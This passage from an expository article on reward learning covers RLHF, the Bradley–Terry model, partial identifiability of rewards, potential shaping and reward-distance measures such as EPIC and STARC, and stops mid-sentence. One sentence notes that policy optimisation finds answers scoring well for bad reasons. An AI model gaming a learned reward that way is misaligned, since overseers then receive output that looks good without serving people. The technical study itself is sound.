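# Whether a learned reward reflects human values or the distribution of the training data

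## How a reward is learned from human choices

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an AI system's objective from what people do or choose, instead of relying on a programmer to specify it. The result is a function, called a learned reward or reward model, that gives higher scores to behaviour or text that people prefer. A second stage of training then adjusts the system to score well. Chatbot developers use the method to teach qualities such as helpfulness and tone, for which nobody has a formula. Researchers often describe the reward model as a model of human preferences, or even of human values. How accurate that description is depends a good deal on how the reward model is built.

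### Rewards, policies and returns

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. For example, a robot might carry a cup of tea from a kitchen to a desk. At each step it is in some *state* (in the kitchen, halfway down the corridor, at the desk with a full cup, or at the desk with a spilt one) and takes an *action*. In the kitchen it can hurry or walk slowly. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that an action in a given state leads to each possible next state. Hurrying gets the robot to the desk in one step but spills the tea one time in five, while walking slowly takes two steps and never spills. The *reward* is a number assigned to each step, say 10 for arriving with a full cup, −5 for arriving with a spilt one and 0 for reaching the halfway point. A *policy* is the rule that selects actions.

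What the robot should maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount* γ between 0 and 1. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, let the reward depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′, so that the return is

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

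With a discount of γ = 0.9, hurrying has an expected return of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7 and walking slowly has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the optimal policy is to walk slowly. With γ = 0.6, walking slowly returns only 6, so the optimal policy is to hurry, even though the reward is the same. Behaviour depends on the reward, the dynamics and the discount, so anyone who infers the reward from behaviour has to separate its effect from those of the other two.

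### Demonstrations and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) tried to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour and found that a large set of rewards makes the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. In the tea robot example, suppose an observer sees only the slow walk, and knows the dynamics, the discount of 0.9 and the zero reward at the halfway point. The observer can conclude only that the reward for a full cup is at least twice the reward for a spilt one. The values 10 and −5 satisfy this, but so does −1 for arriving in either condition, since the slow walk then postpones the loss. To choose among the possible rewards, Ng and Russell used the heuristic of picking the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

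The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. Abbeel and Ng proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that their algorithm yields a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. A learned reward can therefore be useful for producing behaviour even if it poorly describes what the expert wanted.

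Learning from demonstrations also requires someone who can perform the task. Few people could steer a many-jointed, non-human robot through a backflip, but almost anyone can recognise a good one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore asked people to compare short clips of a policy acting in a simulator or an Atari game. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, declared a tie or declined to compare them. The researchers fitted a neural network reward model to the choices so far while the policy trained on the reward and supplied new clips. Simulated robots learned standard tasks from 700 comparisons, and novel behaviours, including the backflip, took about an hour of human time.

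The current policy produced the clips, and a selection rule, rather than the people judging them, chose which pairs they saw. The rule favoured pairs on which several copies of the reward network made different predictions.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into scores, the method needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, a person prefers A with probability

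P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

The second form is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as the difference grows. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. In their experiments, r(A) is the sum of the rewards over a clip, while for a chatbot it is the score of a whole answer.

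Fitting means adjusting r until the recorded choices look as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise is the log loss, which for a single comparison is

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected),

averaged over all the comparisons in the dataset.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The predicted chance that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores with a push of 0.27 (one minus the predicted probability of the person's choice). If the person picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a push of 0.73. If 100 people judge the same pair and 73 pick A, the pushes balance (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays the same. At the best fit, the difference in reward equals the log of the odds in the data, here ln(73/27)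 ≈ 1.

Scores of 102 and 101 would fit the choices equally well, since the formula uses only the difference between them. That difference measures how consistently people choose, which may not match how much they care. The fitted gap is about 2.9 if 95% of people prefer the answer with the tidier layout, but about 0.4 if 60% prefer the answer that handles a medical risk better.

### Training a language model on a learned reward

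Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues gave it the form that most later work starts from. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang and Wu's team built their system, InstructGPT, from GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict internet text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team first trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples.

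The team then took about 33,000 prompts, written by the contractors or submitted by OpenAI's customers, sampled several answers to each from its own models, and had a contractor rank four to nine of them. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs to compare, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The reward model was a copy of the imitation-trained language model, with its last layer removed and a single number as output. The team fitted it to these pairs with the log loss above.

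In the last stage, the policy generated answers to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring ones more likely. This problem is much shorter than the tea robot's. The prompt is the state, the whole answer can count as one action, and the episode then ends, so dynamics and discount hardly matter.

Left alone, this stage tends to find answers that score well for bad reasons. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Apart from an optional term that preserves general language ability, the policy π maximises the average of

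r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.2, an answer that has become a hundred times likelier than it was at the start pays 0.2 × ln 100 ≈ 0.9 points. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

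The problem has an exact solution, which *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives in slightly different notation: π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Training therefore reweights the answers of the starting model, π₀, according to their reward. At β = 0.5, if one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e², or about 7.4. An answer to which the starting model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

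The team measured success by contractors' preferences, and contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. In a test that split the contractors into groups, the reward models predicted the choices of people in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of people in the held-out group 69.6% of the time. Contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so a reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor's choice would have. This is evidence that the reward models had learned something about these people's preferences, at least over the sort of answers that OpenAI's models produced at the time.

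### Reward models in 2026

Developers now use learned rewards alongside other signals. Where a program can check an answer, as with a sum or a piece of code that must pass tests, they mostly let the program give the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task checkable whenever possible and keeping learned rewards for things like open-ended helpfulness. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that every prompt in Mellum 2's reinforcement-learning stage had a programmatic check, so its developers avoided a reward model and its noise. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a more typical mixture, with program checks for logic and code and a reward model for tasks without a checkable answer. Its developers fitted that reward model to preference pairs with the same logistic loss.

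AI feedback is a related method. A language model can grade answers against a written list of criteria, which Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* recommends for subjective domains such as creative writing. AI systems also supply some of the comparisons. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, from 2026, the researcher Nathan Lambert guessed that the leading recipes still use some human preference data, but that synthetic data has a much bigger role and reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. So the claim that a reward model represents people now applies to a smaller part of training than it did in 2022, though it still applies where no program can determine the right answer.

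### What does the reward describe?

Some papers make strong claims that a learned reward reflects human values. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) write in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that reward models "directly encode human value judgments" and call them "the most direct and explicit encoding of human values in AI systems". But they doubt that reward models are suitable proxies for those values, because they found large disagreements between models with similar training. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) fits a reward model to people's choices between plans for undoing an AI agent's mistakes, and says the model's parameters "capture human judgments".

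Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. They listed what had shaped those preferences, including the labelling instructions, the contractors' pay, and the customers whose prompts made up the data. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, adds the interface and the framing of each comparison to the influences that a reward model combines into one number.

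Besides who answers and under what conditions, a learned reward depends on what people are asked about. Suppose a group of people cares about both accuracy and brevity. One laboratory shows them pairs of answers that differ only in accuracy, and another shows them pairs that differ only in length. Everyone chooses honestly, and both reward models fit their data well. The first model has learned nothing from these people about length, and the second has learned nothing from them about accuracy, but each will still score any answer it receives. A policy trained on the first model will therefore differ from one trained on the second, even though the group's values haven't changed.

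How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts a control culture in engineering with an inference culture in economics. Engineers want a policy that performs well, while economists want to recover the preferences themselves and worry first about whether the data could distinguish them from rival explanations. An engineer would treat the difference between the two laboratories as a practical problem and collect comparisons that suit the intended use. But saying that the reward represents human values is the economist's kind of claim, and what people care about, as distinct from what they pick in a labelling task, should not vary with the pairs a laboratory happened to show them.

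If two laboratories ask the same people about different options and learn different rewards, each reward may be a partial description of those people's values. In that case, further comparisons should make the two rewards converge. But if some of the difference would remain after any number of further comparisons of the same kind, each reward reflects the options offered and the assumptions used to fit it as well as people's choices, and calling it a model of their values requires a separate argument.

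## What unlimited data cannot settle about a reward

Some disagreements between learned rewards disappear once people have answered enough questions. Theorists find the ones that remain by assuming they can observe every choice of a given kind as often as they like, and so know the exact probability of each. A reward is *identifiable* from such data if no other reward would have produced the same data. In reward learning, a reward is usually only *partially identifiable*, meaning the data narrow it down to a known set of alternatives.

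### When is the ambiguity harmless?

Skalse and colleagues assume that there is a true reward R* and treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward and returns data. One function returns the optimal policy for the reward in a particular environment. Another returns, for every pair of trajectories (complete paths of states and actions), the probability that a person prefers the first to the second. A learning algorithm receives f(R*) and, with unlimited data, finds some reward R for which f(R) = f(R*).

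The function therefore sorts all possible rewards into groups, with R₁ and R₂ in the same group exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). These groups form the *invariance partition* of f, and an *invariance* is a change to a reward that keeps it in its group. Every reward in the true reward's group fits the data perfectly, so which of them the algorithm returns depends on its design and not on anything people did.

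Let g be the intended use of the reward, such as computing an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for all pairs of rewards, so that it makes no difference which member of the group the algorithm returns. The same ambiguity can be harmless for one use and serious for another. If the data leave the unit of reward open, a robot that maximises the reward behaves identically in any unit, but someone who wants to know how much money a spilt cup of tea is worth learns nothing. Better processing doesn't help, because anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data.

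### Five kinds of change

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. All returns grow or shrink in proportion, so every policy keeps its rank.

*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is less obvious. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) by

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a path has three states: start, middle and goal. The reward is 0 for the step from start to middle and 1 for the step from middle to goal. With a discount of 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the middle state has a potential of 2 and the other two have a potential of 0, the first reward becomes 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the second becomes 1 − 2 = −1. The return is still 1.8 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.9. The new reward is equivalent to the old one, even though it appears to penalize reaching the goal.

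The −1 does not deter the agent from moving to the goal, because shaping lowers the return of the alternatives equally. Suppose the agent can also wait in the middle state. The reward for waiting was originally 0 per step, and after shaping it is 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. Waiting forever therefore has a return of −0.2/(1 − 0.9) = −2, compared with −1 for moving on. Before shaping, the returns were 0 and 1, so moving on is better by 1 in both cases. In general, each later state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. Only the first state's potential remains, and it lowers the return of every path from that state by the same amount.

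*Successor redistribution* moves reward between the possible results of one action. The tea robot of the previous section spilt the tea on one hurried trip in five, and received 10 for a full cup and −5 for a spilt one, an average of 7. If the rewards on hurried trips alone were changed to 5 for a full cup and 15 for a spilt one, the average would still be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7. The robot can't choose whether it spills once it has decided to hurry, so its best policy is the same under both rewards, even though the second gives three times as much for a spilt cup as for a full one.

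*Optimality-preserving changes* are much broader. They can give each state any new long-run value, as long as the rewards make the actions that were optimal attain this value exactly and all others fall short of it by any amount. In the tea robot example, walking slowly was worth 9, so hurrying could be worth anything less, such as 8.99 or minus a million.

Finally, a reward can take any value on transitions that never occur. Some of these transitions are impossible under the dynamics, and others are possible but start from a state the agent cannot reach.

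### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues proved which of these changes each source of data cannot reveal. Their results hold for a fixed environment and assume that people choose exactly as the model of each source specifies. In the table, "fragments" are clips of any length that begin anywhere, and "whole trajectories" are paths that begin at a starting state.

| Source of data | What stays open with unlimited data | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
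|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations that show every optimal action | Optimality-preserving changes | Yes |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | Potential shaping and successor redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with one shared potential for all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
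| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least scaling and the rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least scaling and everything that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave open | Not always |

The two rows on demonstrations assume access to the demonstrator's full policy. Recordings of behaviour narrow down the reward slightly less, because they don't show what the demonstrator would do in states it never visits. The first row also assumes that the demonstrator uses all of the best actions when several are equally good. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour.

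Noisily rational (or Boltzmann-rational) demonstrators take every action sometimes, but take worse actions less often. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(−βd), where d is how far the action falls short of the best one and β sets how careful the demonstrator is. In the tea robot example, hurrying falls short by 2, so a demonstrator with β = 1 walks slowly on 88% of trips. If hurrying were worth minus a million, the demonstrator would almost never hurry. How often the demonstrator hurries therefore shows how much worse hurrying is, which perfect demonstrations don't show. It cannot rule out the reward that gives 15 for a spill, because the demonstrator chooses only between hurrying and walking slowly, and hurrying is still worth 7 under that reward.

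Comparisons do reveal it, since a person can compare a hurried trip with a spill to one without. Comparisons of fragments also reveal potential shaping. In the three-state example, a fragment containing only the last step has a return of 1 under the original reward and −1 under the shaped one. The proof compares this fragment with an empty one, whose return is 0. A person with the original reward prefers the last step 73% of the time, and a person with the shaped reward prefers it 27% of the time.

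The guarantee for fragments holds only if the comparisons are as varied as the theorem assumes, and no laboratory shows people empty clips. If both clips in every pair have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward of each step raises both totals equally, so people's choices can't reveal it. The constant can still change the best policy. Subtracting 5 per step from the tea robot's reward, with the discount at 0.9, makes hurrying worth 2 and walking slowly worth −5 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5, so the best policy changes from walking to hurrying. In a task that never ends, the constant would be a harmless case of potential shaping, but here the trip ends on arrival and the constant is subtracted twice on the slower route. Skalse and colleagues left the general effect of limits on clip length to future work.

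Combining two sources of data can also reduce ambiguity about the reward, because only the ambiguities common to both remain. An expert's ratings of each action's long-run value rule out potential shaping but not successor redistribution, while exact returns for whole trajectories rule out successor redistribution but still allow some potential shaping.

Training rarely reaches an optimal policy, so a learned reward should ideally rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) restates a theorem that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by scaling, potential shaping and successor redistribution. Noisily rational demonstrations and both kinds of noisy comparison provide enough information to determine this ranking, but optimal demonstrations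 do not. So in a fixed environment, with a correct model of choice and unlimited data of the right kind, the remaining ambiguity does not harm a policy trained on the reward. It can do harm if the dynamics change, as a later section explains.

### Why noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones

People who make mistakes are more informative about a reward than people who don't. For the tea robot with a discount of 0.6, hurrying (7 on average) beats a slow walk (6). If the penalty for a spill were 20 instead of 5, hurrying would average only 4 and walking slowly would be best. But someone who always picks the better clip would make the same choices in both cases, because a full cup in a hurry beats a slow walk, which beats a spill. Perfect choices reveal only the order of the outcomes, whereas a risky decision also depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

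Under the logistic model, the log-odds of a choice equal β times the difference in return, so choice frequencies measure that difference. With β = 1, a person would mistakenly prefer the hurried spill to the slow walk about once in 60,000 comparisons if the penalty for a spill were 5, and about once in 200 billion if it were 20. Unlimited data would distinguish the two penalties, but any real dataset would probably contain no such mistakes in either case.

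The distances also depend on an assumption about the noise. If people erred on one comparison in ten however large the gap, their mistakes would carry no information about distance, and the two penalties for a spill would again produce the same data. Smaller departures from the logistic model also change the distances. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which the noise follows a normal distribution. Suppose 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and 99.9% prefer C to D. Both models fit these two percentages equally well, but the logistic model makes the second gap about seven times the first, while a normal distribution with constant spread makes it about five times.

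If the model of choice has more free parameters, comparisons can fail to determine even which option has the higher reward. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets each choice depend on the difference in reward, the attention a person pays to that difference, and a default lean towards one option. The log-odds are attention × difference + default. Log-odds of 1 in favour of A could come from someone for whom A is better by 1, whose attention is 1 and who has no default, or from someone for whom B is better by 2, whose attention is 0.5 and whose default favours A by 2, since 0.5 × (−2) + 2 = 1. The paper proves that with unrestricted defaults any reward can fit the comparisons, and that a larger network or more comparisons of the same kind would not help. An analyst has to rule out the alternatives by assumption or by collecting a different kind of data.

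### One free constant for each prompt

Language-model training is a simple case of the same framework, in which the prompt is the state and the answer is the action, with no later steps. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the model of how they choose uses only the difference between the answers' scores. Adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt therefore doesn't change the model's predictions.

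Fang and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry reward as identifiable up to an additive constant. Because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, that constant can differ from prompt to prompt. In the terms used above, this is potential shaping with a separate potential for each starting state. Comparisons between whole trajectories with different starting points would determine how these potentials differ, but people who rate chatbots rarely compare responses to different prompts, such as a poem and a tax calculation.

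The free constants are harmless for training the policy. The exact solution in the previous section weights each answer by exp(r(x, y)/β), so adding a constant to the rewards for a prompt multiplies the weights of all its answers by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The constants do matter when someone compares scores across prompts. Suppose a developer discards every answer that scores below zero. The developer would keep two answers to a medical question that score 2 and 1, but a reward that fits people's choices equally well could score them −1 and −2, and the developer would discard both. Average scores by topic also depend on the constants, so they are not a reliable measure of where the system serves people best.

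Fang and colleagues also let the reward model learn how much people disagree about each answer, as a spread around its average score. The data then don't determine the scale of the reward either, because doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every choice probability unchanged. The scaling factor could again vary between prompts. This ambiguity does affect training. With β = 0.5, doubling a one-point advantage raises its effect on the odds of an answer from a factor of 7.4 to about 55.

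Fang and colleagues fix the reward's origin and unit by adding two labels to each answer, stating whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose an answer's quality is normally distributed, the thresholds are −1 and 1, and the answer passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. The average is 1, since half the distribution lies above it. About 84% of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below its average, so that point is −1 and the standard deviation is 2. Fang and colleagues prove that two thresholds always suffice. In their experiments, however, the labels came from the scores of other reward models or of language models acting as judges, so the origin and unit are well defined but reflect another model's scoring rather than anyone's preferences.

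### The comparison with utility

A reward can represent someone's values even if data cannot distinguish it from certain altered versions. Economists have long worked with utility functions that have a similar ambiguity. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person with consistent preferences between lotteries behaves as if maximising the average of a utility function, and that these preferences determine the function except for its scale and origin. If u describes the person, so does 3u + 7. Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ in scale and origin, but both measure temperature.

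Skalse and colleagues proved that if people choose between lotteries over whole trajectories, with the return as their utility, their choices determine the reward up to positive scaling, potential shaping with one shared potential for all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable transitions. On trajectories that can happen, these are exactly the changes of scale and origin in the return, which such choices leave open for any utility function. That many rewards fit the same choices is therefore a weak argument against calling a reward a representation of values, since it would count just as much against utility functions.

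All these changes preserve the relative sizes of differences between returns. They do not preserve the reward for a single step, which changed sign in the three-state example. Someone who inspects a learned reward step by step to find out what people like and dislike may therefore be looking at a by-product of the algorithm.

Lotteries and noisy comparisons both fix a scale for differences in value, but only lotteries base it on the trade-offs people would make. Suppose a person would give up a tidy layout to avoid even a 1% chance of a dangerous error in a medical answer. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, the error matters at least a hundred times as much as the layout. The Bradley–Terry model instead bases the scale on how consistently people choose, which gave layout the larger gap in the previous section's example.

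Economists working on dynamic discrete choice, which infers preferences from sequences of decisions, found the potential-shaping ambiguity independently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it through work by Hotz and Miller, Rust, and Magnac and Thesmar, alongside the 1999 result in computer science. The problem is harder in economics because behaviour depends on a person's reward, discount factor and beliefs about the dynamics, and an economist may know none of the three. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that richer data of the same kind do not remove the ambiguity.

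Restricting the form of the reward can reduce this ambiguity. If the reward may not depend on the next state, successor redistribution disappears. If it may depend only on the present state, the lecture note gives a condition on the dynamics under which behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. The condition fails if each state allows only one action, as on the three-state path without the option to wait. The present state then determines the next one, so the shaped reward still depends only on the present state. Where a restriction does work, part of the answer comes from the analyst's assumption about the reward's form, and people's values may not have that form.

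Values may also consist of several objectives. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies a reward with several components that people never rate separately. With two components, unlimited and sufficiently varied comparisons determine everything except the components' order. With three or more, infinitely many rotated sets of components fit the comparisons equally well. The comparisons can then determine an overall preference but not the concerns that make it up.

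### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Two learned rewards are almost never exactly equivalent, so researchers want to measure how much they differ. Subtracting one from the other is a poor measure, because multiplying a reward by a hundred changes its values a lot without changing how it ranks policies, and negating a tiny reward barely changes its values but reverses the ranking.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC. It first converts each reward to a standard form that is the same for all rewards that differ by potential shaping:

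C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random from chosen distributions. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen coverage distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

In the three-state example, if all states are equally likely in the average and every move except middle to goal has a reward of 0, the standard form of the original reward is 0.2 for the first step and about 0.57 for the second. The shaped reward, with values of 1.8 and −1, has the same standard form. The two match only if the shaping also covers impossible moves, such as a jump from start to goal. If an algorithm returned the shaped values on the possible moves and zero on the impossible ones, the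 standard form would be 0.78 and −0.66, and the EPIC distance between the two rewards would be large even though they lead to the same behaviour.

Gleave and colleagues included impossible moves on purpose, since they may become possible in another environment. But a learned reward is often unreliable on moves absent from its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes this objection and proposes a distance called DARD, which uses the environment's dynamics to stay closer to realistic moves.

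EPIC's guarantee depends on the coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues proved an upper bound on the *regret*, the return lost by optimising one reward when the other is the true one. The bound is proportional to K times the EPIC distance, and K grows when the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the optimal policies use. If an optimal policy is certain to make a particular transition at a given time and the coverage distribution gives that transition a probability of one in a thousand, K is at least 1,000.

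They also tested this in a simulated maze, where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. Four rewards learned from synthetic data kept the same ranking whether the coverage came from random actions, an expert or a mixture of the two. They then built a reward called Mirage, which equalled the true reward everywhere except near a remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Random actions rarely led to that spot, and the expert's actions almost never did.

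| Coverage distribution | EPIC distance from the true reward: Mirage | EPIC distance from the true reward: reward learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.017 | 0.069 |
| Expert | 0.00005 | 0.100 |
| Mixture | 0.397 | 0.057 |

Mirage was the much better reward by the first two measurements, but policies trained on it earned a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for policies trained on the reward learned from comparisons and −5.2 for those trained on the true reward. Only the mixture led to the remote spot often enough to show the problem.

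*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) removes the coverage distribution from the definition. A STARC distance standardises each reward to remove the effects of potential shaping and successor redistribution, divides it by its size to remove scaling, and then measures how far apart the two results are. One way to standardise is to fix any reference policy and compute how much better or worse each action is than that policy's average. If the reference policy waits or moves on with equal probability in the middle state, moving on scores 0.09 and waiting scores −0.09 under both the original reward and the shaped one. Rewards for impossible moves do not affect these scores.

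A STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order, and it gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. Skalse and Abate measure an ambiguity by the greatest such distance between any two rewards that fit the data equally well. By this measure, demonstrations from a noisily rational agent leave zero ambiguity in the environment where they were given.

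STARC's drawback is that it needs the dynamics of one particular environment, or at least samples from them. Gleave and colleagues had already explained why a lower bound on regret can't hold in every environment. If actions have no effect, every policy earns the same return, so no mistake in the reward causes regret. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC.

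To use EPIC, an analyst must choose distributions of states, actions and transitions. DARD requires chosen distributions and the environment's dynamics, while STARC in its exact form requires only the dynamics and a few mathematical choices, which change the distance by no more than a bounded factor. Exact calculation is feasible only in small environments. In larger ones, the analyst has to estimate the distance from a sample of transitions and choose where that sample comes from. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses samples that cover few of the possible transitions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated STARC distances for a simulated robot arm. Their estimates ranked four altered rewards in the expected order, but the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9 instead of the correct 0.

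## How the choice of comparisons shapes the learned reward

The theorems above assume that people compare options as often and as widely as the analysis requires. The people who build a real dataset select only a small share of the possible pairs, and they show some of those pairs more often than others. In many datasets, one procedure produces the winners and another produces the losers, so the record "A beat B" partly reflects how each answer got into the pair. These choices can change the learned reward, although in one important case the selection makes no difference.

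### When the selection makes no difference

With unlimited data, the selection of pairs has no effect on the learned reward if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model can express the reward behind those choices, and the comparisons connect all the options, directly or through other options.

To see why, take the common arrangement that *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses, in which a developer draws both answers independently from one distribution, such as the output of a deployed model. If answers i and j have probabilities μᵢ and μⱼ, people see them together with a frequency proportional to μᵢμⱼ. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that a person prefers i. The odds of finding "i beat j" in the dataset, rather than "j beat i", are

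[μᵢμⱼ × pᵢⱼ] / [μᵢμⱼ × (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ).

The probability of sampling a pair cancels out of the odds that i is preferred to j. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of these odds is r(i) − r(j). Sampling a pair less often produces fewer records of it but doesn't change the odds within those records.

A reward model has to fit all the pairs at once. The total loss is a sum with one term per pair, weighted by the pair's frequency, and each term is lowest when the fitted reward gap equals that pair's log-odds. If a single reward achieves this for every pair, it minimises the total loss whatever the frequencies are.

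Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, so that people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. A laboratory that devotes 90% of its comparisons to A and B and 10% to B and C finds a reward gap of 1 in each pair, and so does a laboratory that does the reverse. Neither asks anyone to compare A with C, but both infer a gap of 2 between them. They therefore predict that people would prefer A to C 88% of the time, which is correct only because the Bradley–Terry assumption holds in this example.

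### Pairs that nobody compares

In that example, B links A to C. Without such links, some differences between scores stay undetermined however much data is collected. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this condition using a comparison graph, which has a point for every option and a line between any two that people have compared. If the graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines joins every point to every other, the choice probabilities determine the scores up to one shared constant.

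Suppose a laboratory has four answers to a question about back pain. Two recommend exercise and two recommend a drug, and people only compare answers that recommend the same treatment. Adding or subtracting 10 from the scores of both drug answers doesn't change how well the reward fits their choices. Whether a policy trained on the reward recommends the drug therefore depends on a gap between the drug and exercise scores that people's choices did not determine.

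With finite data, a unique, finite best fit requires a stronger condition. Ford showed in 1957, as the survey restates, that such a fit exists only if, however one divides the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten an option in the other. If an option has won all its comparisons, its score rises without limit, because a higher score always makes the record more probable under the model. This can easily happen by chance. If 95% of people prefer one answer to another and a laboratory asks 20 of them, all 20 agree about 36% of the time, and the best-fitting gap between the two scores is then infinite instead of 2.9. Developers can prevent an infinite gap by penalizing large scores, but the size of the gap then depends on the penalty.

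Datasets for language models are very sparse in this sense. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, for example, each ranking connects only a few answers to the same prompt. A neural reward model can still score the other answers that the policy will write, because it computes every score from the text with the same parameters. The missing connections between answers therefore come from the features the network has learned to use. A later section covers the origin of those features.

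### The closest fit, weighted by frequency

The Bradley–Terry assumption may also be false. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, therefore start from the data instead of a true reward. Each record contains a prompt x, a winner and a loser. Let P(x, y, y′) be the frequency of records in which y beat y′. The *preference distribution* is the share of the records for a given pair in which y is the winner:

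ω(y over y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)].

The bottom of the fraction, rescaled so that it sums to one over all pairs, is the *comparison distribution*. It measures how often each pair appears, whichever answer wins. Pukdee and colleagues proved that minimising the usual log loss is the same as minimising

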